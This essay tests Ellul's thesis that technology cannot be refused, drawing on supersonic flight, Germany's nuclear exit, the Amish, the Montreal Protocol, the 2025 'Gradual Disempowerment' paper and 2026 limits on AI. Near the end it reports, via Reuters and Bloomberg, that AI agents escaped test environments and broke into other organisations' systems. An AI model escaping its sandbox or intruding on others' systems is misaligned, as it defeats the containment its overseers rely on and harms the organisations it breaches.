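Defenders of inevitability can accept that particular people chose and gained, but reply that others would have taken their place. Winner recounts how the physicist Werner Heisenberg made this argument in August 1945, when he and other German scientists held prisoner by the Allies learned of the bombing of Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so distressed that the others feared he would harm himself. Heisenberg argued that Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have discovered fission a few years later, so Hahn was no more responsible than anyone else who might have done it. Two years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener similarly feared that if he and his colleagues suppressed their work on automatic control, the most irresponsible engineers would take it over.

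Replaceability comes in degrees, though. Suppose five companies are building an AI system that can run a hospital, and they would finish after 24, 27, 30, 36 and 48 months. If the fastest gives up, the system arrives only three months later, and if the four fastest give up, two years later. If all five give up, it may not arrive for a long time. Each company can truthfully say that another will build the system if it doesn't, but only because the others reason the same way and keep building.

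One way to test whether people are replaceable is to see what happens when they leave for unrelated reasons. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares economic growth before and after national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. Growth changed more than chance would explain, especially in autocracies, where leaders face fewer limits. So at least some people in power are not interchangeable.

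A similar study could compare hospitals that unexpectedly lost their director just before deciding on AI triage with comparable hospitals that did not. The director hardly matters if nearly all the hospitals in both groups buy the system within a year, but matters a good deal if many new directors reverse their predecessor's plan.

Lobbying is harder to test. Companies probably lobby hardest where strict rules are most likely to pass, so simply comparing places with more and less lobbying would mislead. A better test would be to track proposed rules after a major lobbying company goes bankrupt for an unrelated reason. If its rivals soon make up for its lost spending on the same cause and the rules still fail, the company was replaceable.

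Even a clear result would not settle who is to blame, since a getaway driver is still guilty if the gang had another driver ready. But the result would help in choosing a remedy. Persuading one replaceable director to keep her triage nurses would do little for the city, while an agreement among all the directors might do a great deal.

Scientists have occasionally made such agreements. In 1974 an international group of molecular biologists, worried about the dangers of some DNA research, called a halt to part of it. They lifted the halt the following year, after deciding the safeguards were adequate. Winner saw the episode as a brief exception in a culture that found limits on research unthinkable. But while the halt lasted, a biologist could stop the work without expecting a rival to finish it first.

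## Where Ellul's pessimism went too far

The molecular biologists who halted part of their DNA research in 1974 resumed it the next year. That pause is fairly consistent with Ellul's first law, which says that technical progress is irreversible. Cases in which people gave up a technique and did without it for decades are harder to reconcile with the law.

Ellul discussed one of these cases himself. In *The Technological System* he wrote, "At no time does man forgo using a technological apparatus", and said there were no exceptions. In the next paragraph he mentioned that the United States had given up its supersonic airliner, but he called such decisions very rare.

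### Techniques that people gave up

President Kennedy announced the American supersonic airliner in 1963. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but dropped that feature in 1968 because it weighed too much. Ellul seems to have had this in mind when he listed an American "variable-geometry" aircraft among designs that engineers had tried and found inadequate. But in March 1971 Congress stopped paying for the airliner, after the government had spent about $1 billion. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. Two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

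The countries that went ahead gained little. Only 14 Concordes, built by Britain and France, entered airline service, and the last one retired in 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months. Ellul could therefore say that Congress merely noticed early that supersonic airliners were inefficient, as they were in cost per passenger. But he also wrote that technology must always adapt to the "most advanced, most rapid, most efficient model". In this case the most rapid model was not the most efficient one, and airliners today fly no faster than those of 1960.

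The refusal may not be permanent. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and the American company Boom is developing a new airliner. Even so, the ban had lasted more than fifty years.

Germany gave up nuclear power, a technique that worked and supplied about 30% of its electricity in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, reversed that decision a few months later after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and closed eight reactors almost at once. The last three shut in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because pollution from the increased use of coal plants killed people. If they are right, Germany chose the less efficient method by a measure most people would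 accept.

Ellul could reply that Germany replaced nuclear power with other techniques, first coal and then more wind and solar. That is true, and it defends his law of irreversibility, but not his claim of automatism. Germany was also able to give up nuclear power partly because its neighbours did not. It can buy electricity from France, which kept its reactors.

Human reproductive cloning is a weaker test of whether societies can refuse a technology than it first appears. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of people after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has yet shown that a cloned child exists. But the bans have been easy to keep, partly because cloning is still difficult and dangerous. When Chinese researchers cloned macaque monkeys, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. Demand is also low, since infertile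 couples have other ways to have children.

Gene editing shows that a single researcher can break such limits. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, though most of his colleagues thought nobody should do this yet. But a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and clinics did not start offering the procedure.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

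Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then largely went back to the sword for more than two centuries. The samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer with little training kill a warrior, and the government tightly controlled gunsmiths. People who believe that societies can refuse technology have cited the book ever since.

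Historians of Japan have doubts about whether the country gave up guns. David Howell showed that many villagers kept them throughout the period, mainly to hunt and to drive wild boar from their crops. Japan also fought very few battles between 1638 and the 1850s, so its armies had less use for weapons of any kind. On this account, the Japanese stopped improving guns because they were rarely at war, not because they had renounced them.

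Even the sceptical account is a problem for Ellul. If technique grew by an internal force, Japanese guns should have kept improving in peacetime, as Japanese farming did. The account fits competitive selection much better. The shoguns had defeated their rivals at home and kept most foreigners out, so they had little need for better guns. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan hurried to rearm.

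### How rare is restraint?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people think. Restraint is easy to overlook partly because a technology nobody built leaves little behind. An aviation museum has a Concorde but no Boeing supersonic airliner, so someone who learned history there would conclude that people build whatever they can.

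Maas had earlier drawn lessons for military AI from nuclear weapons, which rivalry between states should encourage more than almost any other technology. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, which is a very clear reversal. By then its government was less afraid of invasion and was preparing to give up power, so this refusal too came when the pressure had eased.

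A list of abandoned technologies can also make restraint look more common than it is. Many projects end because they cost too much or don't work, and ending those takes no restraint. A case counts only if the technique would have been useful to the people who refused it. The South African bomb and the German reactors meet that condition, while human cloning mostly does not.

### Could anything refute the law?

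Ellul could accept all of these cases, because his law covers technique as a whole. A country that gives up five techniques a year and adopts a hundred still gains 95, and no single refusal, however important, will reverse that growth. The law would be refuted by a society whose total stock of techniques shrank while its civilisation continued. The fall of Rome would not count, because Roman civilisation did not continue.

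A law this broad may well be true, but it is little help with a particular decision. German voters wanted to know whether they could close their reactors and keep them closed. Ellul's law was little help with that question because it would have been just as true if the reactors had stayed open.

His later books make the difficulty worse. Ellul argued that a centralised state serves technique, but when France considered giving more power to its regions, he said that this would serve technique too. If centralisation and decentralisation both support a theory, neither is evidence for it. He also took the survival of local cultures as proof only that the system was flexible. In *The Technological Bluff* (1988), he surveyed computers, lasers, space travel and genetic engineering and decided that they had changed nothing fundamental.

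We could make the claim testable by narrowing it. Someone could list techniques that governments or professions had refused even though they worked and people wanted them, then count how many of the refusals lasted thirty years. If one in fifty did, Ellul's "very rare" would be about right. If one in three did, he would have been badly wrong about what people can do, even though technique as a whole had kept growing.

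### The Amish

Ellul's dilemma on page 84 does not allow for a group that keeps its own ways and prospers. The Amish, a Protestant group who live mainly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, travel by horse and buggy and keep their homes off the public electricity grid. Elizabethtown College's Young Center estimates that their population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, a rate at which it doubles roughly every 21 years.

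Amish communities knowingly reject the more efficient method when something else matters more to them, a choice Ellul thought impossible. A church district can agree that a telephone is the quickest way to reach a neighbour and still keep telephones out of its houses, because calls would interrupt family life and replace visits. Several families may share one in a shed by the road.

Outside pressure does change the Amish. When dairies began to insist on refrigerated tanks, Amish farmers in Pennsylvania had to install them or sell their milk for less. They ran the coolers on diesel engines, which kept the farms off the grid.

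Ellul thought groups like the Amish could survive as "leftovers from the past" but would be swept away when there was a conflict, for example in a war. But the Amish population has more than doubled in 25 years, so "leftovers" describes them poorly. Their culture has also survived several American wars. In the Second World War, the United States let Amish conscripts do civilian work, such as forestry and hospital care.

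Ellul was right that the Amish depend on toleration. They rely on other people's soldiers and hospitals, and they sell furniture to customers who drive cars. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Congress has exempted many Amish from social security because they look after their own old people. If the Amish kept growing at the present rate, their population would rise from 400,000 to nearly 12 million in a century, and a government would find it much harder to exempt that many pacifists from its rules.

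The Amish have grown by having large families and keeping most of their children in the church, as very few outsiders join. So their example shows that a group can refuse a great deal of technology and prosper, but it doesn't show that many people want to. It also offers little guidance to a whole society that would like to do the same, because that society would have no larger one around it to provide soldiers and hospitals.

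Ellul later came close to admitting that earlier techniques had left people a choice. In 1988 he wrote that when trains and cars arrived, people could still choose to travel by horse, and that only the computer had removed the choice. But in 1954, when few people outside laboratories had seen a computer, he had written that the choice was already gone.

### Machines in the office

Ellul expected office machines to bring mass unemployment (*The Technological Society*, p. 89). But the number of clerical workers in the United States rose from about 7 million in 1950 to about 17 million in 1980, while computers were spreading through offices. About 18 million people there still do office and administrative work, though their share of all workers has fallen from one in six in 1980 to about one in nine now.

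Ellul wrongly assumed that if a machine reduces the labor needed for a task, it must also reduce the number of jobs in the whole office. Suppose ten clerks process 1,000 forms a day, and a machine lets six clerks do the same work. If the firm still wants 1,000 forms, four clerks lose their jobs. But if the lower cost per form leads the firm to want 2,000, it needs twelve clerks.

Something like this happened to bank tellers. The economist James Bessen found that after cash machines spread, the average American city branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them. At those averages, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with 1,859, so most of the jobs survived. Many disappeared later, as customers moved to banking by phone and computer, and the number of American tellers fell from well over 500,000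 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023.

By 1988 Ellul could see that services were creating thousands of jobs a year in health care, teaching and administration. He said these jobs were socially useful but had no economic value, and he still blamed unemployment largely on computers. He had read the statistical studies and wrote that they did not convince him. Comparing countries might have made him less certain. In 1987 unemployment was around 10% in France, 6% in the United States and 3% in Japan, though the United States and Japan also had plenty of computers.

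Ellul was more accurate when he doubted that teaching all schoolchildren to use computers would lead to many jobs in the field. Only about one American worker in thirty has a computing job today. But many of the others use a computer all day, so the lessons were still useful.

AI could still reduce employment. The firm in the example needed twelve clerks because only people could handle the extra forms. If AI can handle those too, the firm may not need any clerks, and Ellul's forecast could come true seventy or eighty years later than he expected.

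### What he said about the year 2000

Readers sometimes credit Ellul with predictions he quoted in order to criticise. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) points out that the 1960 forecasts at the end of the English edition came from Russian and American scientists. These are some of them, from page 432 onwards.

| What the scientists expected by 2000 | What had happened |
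|---|---|
| Routine trips to the moon | Twelve people had walked on it, the last in 1972 |
| Inhabited artificial satellites | Small crews had lived on space stations |
| Four times as many people, in a stable population | The population had doubled to about 6 billion and was still growing |
| Only synthetic food | Nearly all food still came from farms and fisheries |
| No more famine or disease | Smallpox had gone, but hundreds of millions of people were undernourished |
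| Knowledge sent from electronic banks straight into the nervous system | The web had put a lot of it on screens, where people still had to read it |

Ellul thought the scientists were naive because they described a finished world and skipped the forty years in between. He asked how anyone would persuade people to stop having children naturally, or find work for the farmers whom synthetic food would ruin. The Frailest Thing compares this with the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that forecasters in 1968 assumed somebody would have dealt with the consequences of their inventions by 2018. Ellul's criticism was good, and most of the table supports it.

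Ellul predicted that only a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship could bring about the scientists' world. We cannot test the whole prediction because that world did not arrive, but some pieces of it did, without a dictator, and there were more democracies in 2000 than in 1964. The first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978, and by 2000 clinics in many countries offered the treatment to couples who were eager to pay for it. Ellul had assumed that governments would have to force such things on people, and he underestimated how many would ask for them. This is odd, because elsewhere he explained very well how willingly people accept technique.

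Some of Ellul's other forecasts did better. By his own account, he predicted nuclear electricity in 1950, and critics called him incompetent for it. A Soviet reactor was supplying a power grid by 1954. He also recalled noticing container ships when they were still isolated experiments. By 1968, the American port of Elizabeth had a terminal that could load and unload two containers at once, with eight hectares to store them. Ports elsewhere had to rebuild as well.

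Ellul also foresaw that governments would use computers to combine scattered files on each citizen, and would get round the laws against it. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. But Ellul had added, "There is no chance that judicial supervision of the computer can be useful." In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the collection, and Congress ended it in that form. Judicial supervision was useful in this case, although it came years late and depended on a leak.

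### From a warning to "too late"

Ellul's best defence is that he was giving a warning. In the 1964 foreword, he named three things that could prove his forecast wrong: a general war might destroy technical society, enough people might see the threat to their freedom and assert themselves by changing course, or God might intervene. His translator, Wilkinson, also denied in his introduction that Ellul was a determinist.

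A warning can be useful even if it never comes true. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will get ill unless he stops was not wrong if the smoker stops and stays well. But the doctor can say what stopping means, while Ellul never said how many people would have to assert themselves or what they would have to do. Congress's cancellation of an airliner after a public campaign against it seems to be an example of people asserting themselves, yet Ellul treated it as a curiosity.

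*The Technological System* softened the theory in places. There Ellul wrote that automatism contains "a large measure of indetermination" and that people can divert its choices, though "only with great difficulty". This is a reasonable position, since it lets us ask how great the difficulty is and who would bear it. But a few paragraphs later he wrote that a person choosing between techniques "could not make any other choice", which withdraws most of the concession.

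In 1988 Ellul was gloomier about the future than he had been in 1964, and he still stood by his earlier work. "I have no need to correct or modify anything", he wrote in the foreword to *The Technological Bluff*. But on the first page of the main text, he admitted that he had been wrong in 1977 to think computers were already fast enough and would stop improving. Despite his pessimism, he had expected too little of technique, and his original law of geometric growth would have led him to a better prediction.

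In the same foreword, Ellul says there had recently been a chance to change direction. Small computers could have helped people to decentralise society if a libertarian kind of socialism had come to power and changed how people were paid. He had thought there were a few years at most in which to do this. Those years had passed, and he concluded, "It is now too late to change the course of technique." He did not explain why the change was possible in 1982 but not in 1986. His translator, Geoffrey Bromiley, apparently found it hard to accept that it was too late, since he says in his preface that Ellul wanted to wake people up before the point of no return.

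Ellul objected to critics who called him an enemy of technique, writing that to be against it would be as "absurd as opposition to an avalanche or to cancer". But people do oppose both. They build barriers above villages and use explosives to set off small slides before large ones can form, and the American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991. These successes came from people who worked on one slope or one tumour at a time, the approach Ellul considered useless against technique.

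Events soon cast doubt on Ellul's verdict that it was too late. In September 1987, less than a year after the date on his foreword, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments have since phased out about 99% of them. Industry switched to other chemicals, as Ellul could point out, but governments decided which ones it could use, through a rule that bound nearly every competitor. They changed the course of technical development, even though the technical system remained.

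However, the agreement was unusually easy to reach. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were available fairly soon, and refrigerators work just as well with the new gas. The agreement proves that it was not too late for everything, which is enough to counter Ellul, but it doesn't show that governments could agree to give up something far more valuable.

### Does the 2025 paper do better?

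Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, but that it is still possible to intervene. These statements are consistent, because there can still be time to make a plan even if no one has one yet. Ellul, by contrast, thought in 1988 that the time for prevention had already passed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" is also more specific than Ellul about what people could do. Governments could tax AI revenue progressively and use the money to keep people working in important sectors, for example by paying triage nurses. They could restrict how far AI may own assets or take part in markets, and require AI systems used in law or science to produce work that people can understand. They could also make democratic procedures faster and more representative, and fund better forecasting tools so that voters see trouble earlier.

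Kulveit and colleagues then explain why several of these might fail. Limiting AI means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the stronger the incentive to evade the limits. A hospital company might not bother to evade a rule that costs it £1 million a year, but if the rule cost £100 million, it would hire very good lawyers to get around it. Limits also work badly if only some countries adopt them, because the countries whose people have the least power could end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps" while people look for something better.

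Kulveit and colleagues also admit that they have no convincing picture of how people could still steer a society in which very capable AI does much of the work. They call for research on how to align a whole civilisation of people and machines, but this mostly restates the problem.

"Stopgap" may be slightly too gloomy, since some restraints have lasted for decades. The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted half a century, and the Montreal Protocol is nearly forty years old. But in most cases of lasting restraint, people gave up something that was expensive, unpopular or easy to replace. AI that can do most jobs would be none of these. In that respect it is more like nuclear weapons, which a few countries refused to give up while most others agreed to do without.

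The 2025 argument is easier to test than Ellul's law because Kulveit and colleagues propose things to measure, such as AI's share of economic output. But they also warn that prosperity could hide a loss of influence, and that the harm may be hard to recognise in advance. Both warnings are sensible, but together they could make the argument as hard to refute as Ellul's, because bad results would be taken as confirmation and good results could be explained away as hiding the problem.

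Taxes on AI companies could test the paper's third claim, that people lose influence as societal systems come to rely on them less. Suppose that by 2040 AI makes most of the large investment decisions in some country and does most of the work. If voters there could still pass a heavy tax on AI companies against the companies' wishes, and collect it year after year, they would have kept their influence without being needed, and the claim would look much weaker. If such taxes failed wherever AI did most of the work but succeeded elsewhere, the claim would look much stronger.

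### Limits on AI in 2026

The two largest school districts in the United States announced limits on generative AI in September 2026. According to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* in Education Week, New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Ellul complained that everyone expected schools to adapt immediately to each new technique, but these districts declined to do so with generative AI.

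New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, then reversed that decision in May. The new ban is some evidence against irreversibility, because the city restricted a technique again after allowing it. But the earlier reversal is a reason to wait before calling the new ban a success. The schools risk fairly little by banning chatbots, since they won't soon lose pupils to a faster competitor. The ban can't do much about homework, though, because a 13-year-old can still use a chatbot at home.

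In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv tried a different kind of limit and began accepting no more than two papers a month from each submitter. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, Times Higher Education reported. arXiv had called the cap a stopgap in its announcement, the same word the 2025 paper uses for limits on AI.

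Submissions might have risen further without the cap, so the record does not show that it had no effect. But such a cap would be weak. Five researchers who work together and take turns submitting can post ten papers a month without breaking the rule. The cap also applies to the number of papers a person submits, whether or not AI wrote them. It could still help by stopping one person from posting fifty.

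The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it expected to earn €1 billion by breaking the rules, it might prefer to pay, so the power to keep a model off the market probably matters more. A company cannot avoid the rules by moving its offices abroad, because they apply to what it sells in Europe.

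The Commission has not yet shown how firmly it will use these powers. In early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks, after their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that such testing is exempt from the law because it counts as research.

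Even firm enforcement would address only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The Commission can act against a company whose model is dangerous, but it cannot use these powers to make an insurer that uses a safe model keep any human assessors.
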